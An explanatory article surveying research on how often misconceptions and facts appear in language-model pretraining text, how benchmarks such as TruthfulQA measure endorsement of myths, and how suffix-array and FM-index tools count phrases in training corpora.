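# How often misconceptions appear in pretraining text, and whether models endorse them

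## What it means for a language model to repeat a misconception

A misconception is a false claim that many people believe or repeat, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes repeat misconceptions as if they were true. They learn to write from a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that comes mostly from the web. Some passages in the corpus present a misconception as true (endorsing mentions), while others state it to say that it is false (debunking mentions). A post against vaccination and a fact-check of that post may contain the same sentence.

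Researchers want to know whether the number of such passages, or the balance between the two kinds, predicts which misconceptions a model will endorse, meaning affirm or take for granted in its answers. People who assemble a corpus can delete or add text, but they need to know which text leads a model to endorse misconceptions.

### Next-token prediction

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next in the corpus gets a higher probability. Training reduces the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin,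 2026) describes the result as an approximation to the distribution of language given its context, rather than a stock of ready-made sentences.

The training loss does not depend on whether the text is true. Suppose, with invented figures, that the words "If you smash a mirror, you will have" occur 100 times in a corpus, followed by "seven years of bad luck" 80 times and "a mess to clean up" 20 times. A model that gives the superstition probability *p* and the mess 1 − *p* has an average loss of −0.8 log *p* − 0.2 log(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = 0.8. The best predictor of this text therefore gives the superstition a probability equal to its share of the continuations. If the software draws at random from the model's probabilities, a user sees the superstition 80% of the time, and if it always takes the most likely continuation, the user sees it every time. Lin makes the general distinction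 between the distribution a model has learned and any one sample from it. Because the two can differ, a single answer is weak evidence about the distribution.

The mirror example leaves out that exact wording rarely recurs, so models have to generalize from similar contexts. The phrase "it is a myth that" is one such context, and a model that predicts well should give the false claim a high probability after it and a much lower one in the middle of a medical textbook. A user's question is another context, and the corpus does not determine whether the model's answer will resemble the forum post or the fact-check. Most of the uncertainty about misconceptions comes from this.

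A base model has been through pretraining only. Companies turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses example answers and often reinforcement learning from human feedback. This kind of reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers people prefer. Post-training changes the same weights that pretraining set, so when a chatbot rejects a myth, we cannot tell from the answer alone whether the rejection comes from the pretraining corpus or from post-training.

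### Imitated and invented falsehoods

A language model can give a false answer because it learned the falsehood from its training text or because it generalized poorly from that text. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, to multiply 1241 by 123, and it answered 14812 (the product is 152,643). Presumably no web page contained that answer, and the model had failed to generalize from the arithmetic it had seen. GPT-3 also answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack, which people do say. Lin and colleagues call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it has a high likelihood on the training distribution. Learning that distribution better should correct the multiplication but make the answer about coughing more likely.

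In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) studied errors on arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from other birthdays. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates. They proved that a base model's error rate on such facts is at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data, less some small corrections. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound holds for models with well-calibrated probabilities, which ordinary pretraining tends to produce.

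The theorem assumes an error-free corpus, so it does not cover misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues attribute copied misconceptions to "garbage in, garbage out" and do not treat them formally because they consider the mechanism self-evident. The theory therefore has a formula relating invented facts to how often a fact appears in the corpus, but none for copied misconceptions.

Some of the literature also gives the two kinds of error different names. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the training data or with the user's input. By this definition, a model that describes a nonexistent Hong Kong bookshop is hallucinating, while one that repeats a falsehood its corpus supports has a problem of factuality. Whatever the terms, the distinction matters when counting mentions, because invention is more common where the corpus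 has little on a subject and imitation where it has a great deal that is wrong. A single error rate that combines the two could hide the relation each has with frequency.

Larger models still fabricate information. The tests in *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) included requests involving plausible but nonexistent things, such as software packages. The fabrication rate fell from 88% for models with at most 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to 61% for those with 80 billion or more, though the trend narrowly missed statistical significance. On prompts involving made-up packages in two popular programming ecosystems, the largest models fabricated 85% of the time.

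### TruthfulQA and the effect of scale

To measure imitation, Lin and colleagues built a benchmark of 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. They tested an initial batch on the largest GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, even if it was only "No comment".

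The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions. The human figure was 94%, but it came from one participant, who answered 250 of the questions with access to the internet. GPT-3 often gave noncommittal answers with this prompt, and only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the participant's.

The benchmark became famous for showing that larger models gave fewer true answers. With the ordinary prompt, the smallest GPT-3, at 350 million parameters, gave 37% true answers, and the largest, at 175 billion, gave 20%. In GPT-Neo/J, a similar family of models with a different training set, the share fell from 44% to 27%. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that you smash a mirror. A larger one answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest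 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

Part of this decline arises because small models give more uninformative answers, which can count as true. In the GPT-3 family, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose with size, from 14% to 18%. But uninformative answers cannot explain all of the decline, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where the score depends on the probabilities a model assigns to prewritten answers and evasion is less possible.

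Lin and colleagues had three pieces of evidence that these falsehoods were imitations. GPT-Neo/J showed the same decline, although they had not selected the questions against it. Paraphrasing the questions changed the results little. And when they edited one to three words of each question to turn it into plain trivia, larger models did better, as they usually do. This evidence makes the wording an unlikely explanation, but it does not establish that the false answers were common in the training text, which the definition of an imitative falsehood requires. The study did not count them there.

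The tendency of larger models to be less truthful did not last. An appendix to the same paper reports newer models whose truthfulness began to rise again at the largest sizes. One was InstructGPT, a GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human preferences. Another was DeepMind's Gopher, whose pretraining text had been filtered more heavily for high-quality and scientific sources. A model from Anthropic improved with size when it had been trained to respond as if given a prompt asking for honest and helpful answers. Without that training, it got worse with size, as GPT-3 had. The benchmark's 2025 update, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, reports that the downward trend had stopped even for base models, and that the strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to a human baseline. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, and the update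 takes this as a sign that post-training accounts for much of the difference. It is less certain how base models would do when writing their own answers.

So a model that predicts human text better does not necessarily repeat more human errors. Larger models may have become better at recognizing whether a context calls for fact or folklore. They may also look more truthful because they saw the test's answers in training. Bang and colleagues consider TruthfulQA saturated because its questions now appear in training data. They also found faults in the answer key. More than 200 of the answers that the usual multiple-choice scoring marked wrong for one large model, about a quarter of the test, could have been factually correct.

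The multiple-choice format also had weaknesses. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's makers replaced that version with a choice between one true and one false answer, but this helped less than they hoped. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a basic classifier on six surface features of the answers, including length, hedging and the number of negations, and it identified the true answers with 68.9% accuracy. Negation contributed most, partly because the right reply to a myth is often "no". A model can therefore gain points by sounding like a debunker without getting the particular myth right. Namjoo and colleagues have released a reduced set of 476 pairs in which these features are nearly useless.

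TruthfulQA is still widely used, but its main result is out of date, and current assistants do well on familiar myths. For example, in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all eleven vaccine myths they were given.

### Three hypotheses about frequency

A pretraining corpus can contain both posts claiming that vaccines cause autism and articles refuting it. How might these passages together affect what a model trained on them says about the claim?

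One hypothesis is that every mention of a misconception, even a refutation, makes a model more likely to endorse it. An article denying that vaccines cause autism still puts "vaccines", "cause" and "autism" together, and training on it strengthens that association. If the model learns the association more readily than the denial, fact-checking articles increase endorsement of the claims they refute.

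Another view is that only posts endorsing a misconception affect whether the model repeats it. On this view, debunking articles teach the model what such articles look like but don't change its answers in other contexts, however many there are in the training data.

Alternatively, a model's answer may depend on the balance between passages that endorse a misconception and passages that debunk it. A question about vaccines and autism would then draw an answer that resembles typical passages on the subject. The relevant measure would be the support share, which is endorsing mentions divided by endorsing plus debunking mentions, with unclear ones left out. With 300 endorsing posts and 700 refutations, the support share is 0.3, and it stays at 0.3 if both numbers grow tenfold.

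The hypotheses differ in what they predict when someone changes the corpus and trains the model again:

| Change to the corpus | Every mention counts | Only endorsing mentions count | The balance counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More endorsing posts | endorsement rises | endorsement rises | endorsement rises |
| More debunking articles | endorsement rises | no change | endorsement falls |
| Twice as much of both | endorsement rises | endorsement rises | no change |

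When people say that models learn falsehoods from the web, they usually mean the case in the top row, where the hypotheses all predict the same result. Their predictions differ for debunking text, and so does the advice for someone cleaning a corpus. If the first hypothesis is right, they should remove fact-checks along with the myths, and if the last is right, they should look for more fact-checks. Mixtures are also possible. For example, a refutation might lower endorsement, but by less than a supporting post raises it.

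### An early guess about GPT-3

*AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani, 2023) contains a version of the idea that debunking protects a model. The study mainly tested whether people can spot false tweets. The researchers generated the tweets by asking GPT-3 for accurate information and disinformation on eleven topics, such as climate change, the flat Earth, and vaccines and autism. GPT-3 complied with 99 of 101 requests for accurate tweets but only 80 of 102 requests for false ones, a difference far too large to be due to chance. It was less likely to produce false tweets on some topics, including vaccines and autism.

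Spitale and colleagues assumed that the cause was in the training data. They reasoned that if the corpus contains a lot of text that contradicts what the model is prompted to write, the model will tend to output that text instead. They concluded that GPT-3's corpus must contain more debunking of the link between vaccines and autism than of the other conspiracy theories in their study.

They inferred the make-up of the corpus from the model's behaviour rather than counting what was in it, so the behaviour cannot also be evidence that the corpus explains it. The measure is also awkward, because declining to write a false tweet on request is different from giving a true answer to a sincere question. About ten requests per topic is a small sample for ranking topics. Post-training could also produce this reluctance, if the version of GPT-3 they used had been through any.

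The guess is also less precise than the hypothesis about balance, because it compares how often myths on different topics are debunked but not how often they are endorsed. People mostly debunk claims that are already circulating, so a heavily refuted myth may also be heavily asserted. Testing the guess requires both numbers for each claim. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) later estimated them for twelve medical claims, including one about vaccines and autism.

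## How often a fact appears in training text and whether models know it

Researchers counted facts in pretraining text before anyone counted misconceptions. In 2022, four groups studied whether a model's answers depend on how often the subject of a question appears in its training text or on the web, and all four found some relation. Their results made it reasonable to expect that how often a misconception is mentioned might predict whether a model endorses it.

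### Arithmetic and trivia

Multiplication makes a clean test because its rules are the same for every number, so a model that has learned them should handle 23 as well as 24. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested this on GPT-J-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model. It was trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection of English text, so they could count how often each number appeared in the training data. They asked the model to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. With two worked examples in the prompt, it got 36% of the answers right, but its accuracy on problems with 23 and problems with 24 differed by more than 20 percentage points.

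They measured the effect as a performance gap, the accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the numbers minus the accuracy on the least frequent tenth. For multiplication the gap was 78 points. It rose to 90 when they ranked the questions by how often the first number appeared within five words of the correct answer. For addition, where the model was right 88% of the time, the gap was only 17 points. For converting decades into years, which only requires appending a zero, the gap disappeared once the prompt contained eight examples.

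Razeghi and colleagues made no causal claim, and common numbers may be easier for other reasons. Ten, for example, is frequent in text but also simple to multiply by. Current models do this sort of arithmetic easily, so the figures are out of date. But the results on the decades task already suggested that a frequency effect can vanish when a model has learned a general rule. The effect could also vanish for misconceptions if a model learned to recognize folklore in general.

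Trivia is closer to misconceptions, since a model can't work out Dante's birthplace from a rule. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents that could have taught a model the answer to a trivia question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. They found these mentions by running an entity linker, a program that matches different names for the same person or place to one database entry, over 2.1 terabytes of text from five corpora. The largest version of BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

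To check whether rare facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues also looked at people's answers to questions from another set, Natural Questions. These people could read the background text, and they did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Models' accuracy also depended on whether the names in the question and answer appeared together. When the two names shared fewer than five documents, accuracy no longer correlated with the number of documents mentioning only one of them, such as Dante without Florence.

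The strongest evidence came from deleting documents and retraining. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of filtered web pages. They picked 100 trivia questions from each frequency band (1 to 10 relevant documents, 10 to 100, and so on), deleted all the relevant documents for those questions, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model did much worse than the original on questions with many deleted documents. Its performance changed little on questions with only a few, because the original model had answered those poorly too.

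This experiment is unusually direct, but the new model was also slightly worse in general, because the deletions removed about 30% of C4 and the model trained for 30% fewer steps. Kandpal and colleagues reported results only for the questions whose documents they had deleted. Without a comparison to untouched questions, we can't tell how much of the drop in accuracy came from the general decline.

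The counts were rough. When the researchers read one document counted as relevant for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something useful, and 40% contained nothing relevant. The trend was visible despite these errors. The choice of corpus also mattered little. Kandpal and colleagues compared document counts from five corpora using Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings match on a scale from −1 to 1. Every pair of corpora correlated at between 0.87 and 0.97. At least for trivia, then, a public corpus can stand in for a company's secret one.

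### Popular subjects and larger models

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used the monthly page views of a subject's Wikipedia article to estimate how often the web discusses it, rather than counting text. They gave ten models their test, PopQA, which has 14,000 questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure. The correlation between the logarithm of a subject's page views and a correct answer was about 0.4 for the best GPT-3 model and about 0.1 for GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small model.

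A correlation of 0.4 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Some of that variation depends on the kind of question. Models did well on the countries of obscure subjects, probably because a name often reveals the country. Page views would be an odd measure for misconceptions, since they reflect how many people look something up, and a page refuting a myth can be as popular as one promoting it.

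Larger models improved mostly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, and GPT-3 scored only 19%. Kandpal and colleagues found that scale helped with rare facts too, but by their extrapolation, a BLOOM model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match people on the rarer questions in Natural Questions. That extrapolation goes far beyond the models they studied and is not a reliable forecast for models with better data and training. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude in their review of the field, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that scaling has raised average performance but failures on infrequent knowledge persist.

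### Learning that words go together

A model could answer the question about Dante by learning only that "Dante" and "Florence" tend to appear together, without learning that he was born in Florence. The difference hardly matters for trivia, since the answer is still right, but it matters a great deal for misconceptions because a refutation contains the same words as the claim it refutes.

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) tried to measure this kind of shortcut. They studied 32 BERT-type models, which fill in a missing word instead of continuing a text. To complete "Barack Obama was born in", such a model might ignore "born" and choose Chicago, the place that appears most often alongside Obama in the training text.

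Instead of retraining the models, they estimated the effect of co-occurrence from the existing ones. They drew a diagram of which variables they assumed to influence which others, and used it to decide what to hold constant. The estimate has the form

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z).

Here X is whether a word appears with the subject more often than any other word in the corpus, Y is whether the model predicts that word, and Z is how often the word and the subject appear together, grouped into five bands. The analysis compared the word most frequently found with the subject to the second most frequent within each band, then averaged over the bands.

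For BERT-base, being the most frequent companion raised the chance of a prediction by 18.5 percentage points, while the presence of the exact sentence in the training text raised it by only 3. Across 25 versions of BERT, the effect averaged almost nothing for people's occupations and 58 points for capital cities. In RoBERTa, a related model, the overall effect was 6 points. All these estimates assume that the diagram includes everything that affects both the text and the prediction, which Elazar and colleagues acknowledge they could not test.

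Their prompts included sentences that denied or changed the relation, such as "X is not located in Y" and "X is mistakenly believed to be in Y", the second of which could appear in a fact-check. In one example, the model completed "Paris is not the capital of" with "France". The association between the words outweighed the denial in the prompt. The experiment does not show what happens when the denial is in the training text.

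A later experiment, reported in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024), changed the training text of newer models. It gave LLaMA 3 and Gemma, two openly released model families, further training on invented facts such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", each worded in ten ways. The models then gave "Copperton" a much higher probability than other cities after "The capital city of Andoria is", but nearly the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not".

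Other tests suggested that the models had learned little more than the pairing. The 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 answered every simple question about the facts, but its accuracy was 39% on questions that required combining two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for. Zhang, Li and Wu then trained the models on passages that gave the facts indirectly. These passages assigned a colour to each of several cities and then gave the colour of the capital, so the right city appeared with the country no more often than the wrong ones did. After this training, accuracy on the two-step questions rose to 92.5%, and the models distinguished "is" from "is not".

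These results somewhat support the hypothesis that every mention of a misconception makes endorsement more likely, since the models learned the pairing more readily than the relation. However, the training text about Andoria contained no denials for the models to learn from. Twenty pairs of invented facts in ten wordings are also a poor imitation of a pretraining corpus, where a well-known claim appears in thousands of different contexts.

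### Familiar statements and dominant associations

Models can also rely on what they learned in training when asked to reason from a given premise. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models a premise and asked whether a conclusion followed from it. They chose the premises at random, so the conclusion almost never followed. For instance, the premise that George Bush resided in Texas does not imply that he is a politician from Texas. Three models, LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, were about twice as likely to accept the inference if they had separately judged the conclusion to be true. McKenna and colleagues call this attestation bias, because they take the model's judgement as a sign that the training text attests the statement. LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, so post-training cannot have caused the bias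 in them.

The names in an inference seemed to prompt GPT-3.5 to accept it. When the researchers replaced the people and places in valid inferences with other well-known ones, without changing the logic, the share that the model accepted fell from 92% to 55%. With obscure names, it fell to 67%.

So a model may agree too readily when a user offers an irrelevant argument for a familiar claim. But McKenna and colleagues measured attestation by asking the models whether a statement was true, false or unknown, not by searching a corpus for it. A model that has seen thousands of refutations of a myth may judge it false, and the myth would then count as not attested. Attestation bias is therefore weaker evidence about frequency than its name suggests.

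*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives frequency a more explicit role. Overshadowing occurs when a common association displaces a rarer one that is also true. In one example, a Qwen chat model was asked about a famous African researcher in machine learning and named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. The association between Bengio and machine learning had outweighed the word "African".

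The definition uses two groups of true statements that share some words. Suppose *m* statements complete "Happy New" with "Year", and a smaller number, *n*, complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Day". If a model writes "Happy Groundhog Year", the common group has overshadowed the rare one. The relative hallucination rate, *R*, is the probability of this error divided by the probability that the model correctly writes "Year" after "Happy New".

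The researchers trained models from scratch on artificial sequences in which the ratio *P* = *m*/*n* ranged from 2 to 100. They found that *R* = α log(*P*/*P*<sub>c</sub>), where α and *P*<sub>c</sub> are constants fitted to the results. Under this formula, the rate rises as much between ratios of 2 and 10 as between 10 and 50, because each step is a fivefold increase. The rate also rose with model size and when the distinguishing words made up a smaller part of the prompt. Every training statement was correct, so a model can produce falsehoods of this kind without having seen any.

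The researchers raised the ratio by adding common statements while keeping the number of rare ones the same, so the results cannot show whether the ratio matters or just the number of common statements. The formula therefore doesn't establish the hypothesis about balance, even though it contains a ratio and no total.

For a test on real text, the researchers used OLMo-7B, whose developers have published its training corpus, Dolma. They asked it for people who met two conditions and compared the answers with the number of mentions in Dolma. When they asked for outstanding male nurses, the list included a woman, and the corpus had 112,177 mentions on the female side and 5,124 on the male side. When they asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, OLMo brought up Albert Einstein. Affirmative mentions outnumbered negated ones by 11,365 to 7,265, a ratio of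 only 1.6.

The Einstein case may bear on debunking, since the model ignored the word "not" despite a sizeable number of negated mentions. But the paper lists only five such errors and no rare combinations that OLMo got right, so we cannot tell whether the ratio predicts anything. The researchers say that nobody yet has a precise way to measure the popularity of real-world knowledge.

In recent models, strong associations can still override what a prompt says. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fit two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. They put 2,925 of these questions to GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models in eight configurations. When the models saw only the two candidates' names, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%. In many of these errors, the model answered correctly when asked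 about the deciding fact on its own, so ignorance doesn't explain those errors.

Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to how often associations appear in pretraining text, and they prove a theorem to that effect. The theorem assumes that the prompt does not change which of the two candidates the model ranks as more plausible, so the prior frequencies determine the result almost by assumption. Their experiments show that recent models make these errors, but the link to frequency remains a theory because Hu and colleagues did not count the associations in any corpus.

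### How much a count says about a single answer

Open corpora have allowed closer tests than were possible in 2022. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tested the newer OLMo2 models on relations that hold in both directions, such as being someone's sibling, and used a search index to count names in Dolma. OLMo2-13B accepted that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. In general, the models recognized a fact more often when the famous name came first. When both names were frequent, the order made no significant difference.

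This confirms that frequency in the corpus affects recognition. Yet the model responds differently to the two sentences, even though a document that mentions both Maradonas counts the same for either one. Both sentences are true, so the pattern might partly reflect a tendency to say yes when a statement opens with a famous name. Such a tendency would matter for misconceptions, where saying yes is the error.

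In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) report a less encouraging result from testing whether counts can identify the individual answers a model gets wrong. For the RedPajama models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, they counted how often n-grams (short runs of consecutive tokens) from the questions and answers appeared in the 1.3-trillion-token training corpus. They scored each count by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

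Counts from the wording of the question reached only about 0.6 on the two sets of general-knowledge questions. They had no measurable relation to accuracy when the model had to answer from a supplied passage, although the frequency of the answer itself predicted accuracy well there. On the general-knowledge questions, very frequent answers were often wrong, apparently because the model had fallen back on stock phrases. The model's own confidence, measured as the average log-probability it gave to the tokens of its answer, predicted accuracy better than any count. Adding counts to this measure usually helped a little. On TriviaQA, for example, it raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1%.

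This result differs from the steep rise that Kandpal and colleagues found partly because the studies counted different things. The n-grams of a question include fragments such as "Published on Feb", whose frequency has little to do with whether the corpus contains the answer. Averaging may explain the rest. Kandpal and colleagues plotted the average accuracy of at least 500 questions at a time, and a clear trend across thousands of questions is compatible with poor predictions about any one of them. If a model answers 25% of rare questions and 55% of common ones correctly, and a test has equal numbers of each, then using a question's group to predict whether the model will answer it correctly gives an AUROC of only 0.66. A study of a dozen misconceptions has only a dozen data points with which to find a trend.

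### From facts to misconceptions

Text that mentions both Dante and Florence rarely contradicts the claim that he was born there. A few pages may give the wrong city, but they are unlikely to agree on which one. More documents that mention both therefore mean more evidence for the right answer, and counting them without checking what each one says causes little error.

For misconceptions, the number of documents containing both terms, such as "vaccines" and "autism", indicates how much the model has seen on the subject but not whether those documents support the myth. The results for trivia suggest that models know facts better when they have seen them more often. This could mean that a model trained on more documents about vaccines and autism is more likely to endorse the myth, if it learns the myth as a fact, or more likely to reject it, if it learns that vaccines do not cause autism.

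A myth's total mentions don't show how many repeat it and how many debunk it. For example, two invented myths might have 1,000 mentions each. The first, that eating walnuts after dark causes nightmares, circulates on food blogs, and hardly anyone has checked it. The second, that copper bracelets drain phone batteries, started as a brief scare, and most of the text about it comes from newspapers explaining that it is false. The last row of the table shows what happens if the bracelet scare becomes nine times as big.

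| Myth | Endorsing mentions | Debunking mentions | All mentions | Support share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walnuts and nightmares | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.9 |
| Copper bracelets and batteries | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Copper bracelets, after a bigger scare | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 | 0.1 |

If every mention counts, a model should endorse the walnut myth and the original bracelet myth equally often. If the balance between endorsing and rejecting mentions counts, it should tend to affirm the walnut myth and reject the bracelet myth. If only endorsing mentions count, it should also endorse the walnut myth more often, so comparing these two myths cannot distinguish the last two hypotheses.

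With the bigger scare, the three possibilities do lead to different predictions. Both myths now have 900 endorsing mentions, so if only those matter, the model should endorse the myths equally. If the balance between endorsing and debunking mentions matters, it should still endorse the walnut myth much more. If the total number of mentions matters, it should endorse the bracelet myth more, even though nine-tenths of the text about that myth says it is false.

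Real myths are harder to compare because a famous myth often has a famous correction. If corrections rose in proportion to total mentions, obscure and famous myths would have the same support share, and the total would not predict that share. If fact-checkers concentrated on the most famous myths, the share would fall as the total rose. A study that used only totals might then find that the most-mentioned myths are the least endorsed, but totals alone would not show whether this was due to debunking or to something else about famous myths.

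Counting errors also distort the results more for misconceptions than for trivia. In the trivia study, irrelevant documents mostly added noise. When a researcher counts a refutation as an endorsement, the count of endorsements becomes too high and the count of refutations too low.

Like the totals, the retraining experiment doesn't separate text that makes a claim from text that refutes it. Deleting every document that mentions both vaccines and autism would remove both kinds, so any change in the model's answers would be their combined effect. Measuring each effect separately would require finding the passages, sorting them by whether they make or refute the claim, and then deleting or adding one kind at a time.

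## Searching training corpora for mentions of a misconception

Reading a trillion-token corpus from start to end for every query would be far too slow, so researchers build an index first. An index is data, computed once, that lets a program go straight to the places where a word or phrase occurs. The type of index affects which mentions of a misconception a search can find and whether the count is exact.

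### How a suffix array works

A suffix array is a list of every position in a text, sorted by the words that begin there. Take the tiny corpus "bats are blind. bats are not blind." It has nine tokens if each word and each full stop counts as one. A suffix is the text from one of these tokens to the end. In alphabetical order, with the full stop before the letters, the nine suffixes are:

| Rank | Starting token | Suffix | Token before it |
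|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | . | blind |
| 2 | 4 | . bats are not blind. | blind |
| 3 | 2 | are blind. bats are not blind. | bats |
| 4 | 6 | are not blind. | bats |
| 5 | 1 | bats are blind. bats are not blind. | (start of text) |
| 6 | 5 | bats are not blind. | . |
| 7 | 8 | blind. | not |
| 8 | 3 | blind. bats are not blind. | are |
| 9 | 7 | not blind. | are |

The second column, 9, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 8, 3, 7, is the suffix array. (The last column matters only for a compressed index described below.)

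Sorting puts suffixes that begin with the same words next to each other. To count "bats are", a program finds the first suffix that begins with that phrase, at rank 5, and the last, at rank 6, so the count is 6 − 5 + 1 = 2. For "bats are blind", the first and last are both at rank 5, so the count is 1.

The program finds each end by binary search. It compares the query with the middle entry, discards the half of the list that cannot contain the answer, and repeats. A list of nine entries needs at most four comparisons, and a list of 1.4 trillion needs about 40.

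A word-pair query matches documents that contain both words, such as "bats" and "blind", anywhere in the text. The table below lists the two sentences as separate documents, along with three more.

| Document | Phrase "bats are blind" | "bats" and "blind" |
|---|---|---|
| bats are blind. | match | match |
| bats are not blind. | no match | match |
| it is a myth that bats are blind. | match | match |
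| bats cannot see. | no match | no match |
| blind people can hear some bats. | no match | match |

The phrase query misses one denial because "not" interrupts the phrase, but it returns the other, so a sentence can match the exact phrase without endorsing the myth. The word-pair query returns more of the discussion, but also a sentence unrelated to the myth. Neither query returns "bats cannot see".

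### infini-gram

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built suffix arrays for four open corpora with 5 trillion tokens in total: Dolma (3 trillion), RedPajama (1.4 trillion), the Pile (380 billion) and C4 (200 billion). Their search engine, infini-gram, stores each token in two bytes and its place in the suffix array in five, so the index for RedPajama takes up about 10 terabytes. One machine with 128 processors built that index in about two days. Counting a phrase in RedPajama takes under 20 milliseconds on average, even if the phrase is 1,000 tokens long.

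The search also returns the position of every match, so infini-gram can retrieve the document containing each match. Researchers need these documents to sort the mentions by stance.

The engine has a free public service that can join phrases with AND and OR. To cover several wordings at once, a researcher could search for "vaccine" or "vaccines" together with "autism" or "autistic". These combined counts are less reliable than phrase counts. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation, two terms count as occurring together only if they are at most 100 tokens apart, although users can raise the limit to 1,000. If a term has more than 50,000 matches, the engine estimates the total from a random 50,000 of the documents containing it.

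Sampling can miss rare combinations. Suppose 5 million documents contain one term and 100 of them also contain the other nearby. A random sample of 50,000 would include one of those 100 on average, and about 37% of such samples would include none. According to the documentation, even simple pairs such as "birds" and "oil" can return zero. Users can raise the sample to 500,000, but a count of zero for two common words still doesn't mean that they never appear near each other in the corpus.

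Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) later used the same kind of index to search in the other direction, from a model's answer to its training text. Their tool, *OLMoTrace*, takes an answer from an OLMo model, developed by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and finds long passages that also appear word for word in the training data. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length. They warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an answer, so a match doesn't establish where a misconception came from. Matches can also be irrelevant. When the software developer Simon Willison asked an Olmo 3 model about himself, it wrongly answered that he worked at Anthropic, and the documents the tool highlighted had nothing to do with him.

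### infini-gram mini and the FM-index

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Infini-gram mini* that a suffix array takes up about six times as much space as the text it indexes. They replaced the suffix array with an FM-index, a compressed structure common in bioinformatics.

An FM-index relies on the last column of the first table, which gives the token before each suffix. From top to bottom, the column reads "blind, blind, bats, bats", then the start of the text and a full stop, then "not, are, are". Identical tokens are next to each other because the same words often precede similar text, and such runs compress well. This rearrangement is called the Burrows–Wheeler transform, and a program can recover the original text from it.

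It can also count a phrase by working backwards. For "bats are blind", it starts with the suffixes that begin with "blind", at ranks 7 and 8. The tokens before them are "not" and "are", so "are blind" occurs once. The "are" at rank 8 is the first "are" in the last column, and the transform preserves order, so it begins the first suffix that starts with "are", at rank 3. The token before that suffix is "bats", so "bats are blind" occurs once.

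The real index works on bytes rather than words and keeps only one in 32 entries of the suffix array. It is 0.44 times the size of the text. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one machine. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text in these corpora, would take 1,200 days of machine time. They could divide that work among many machines.

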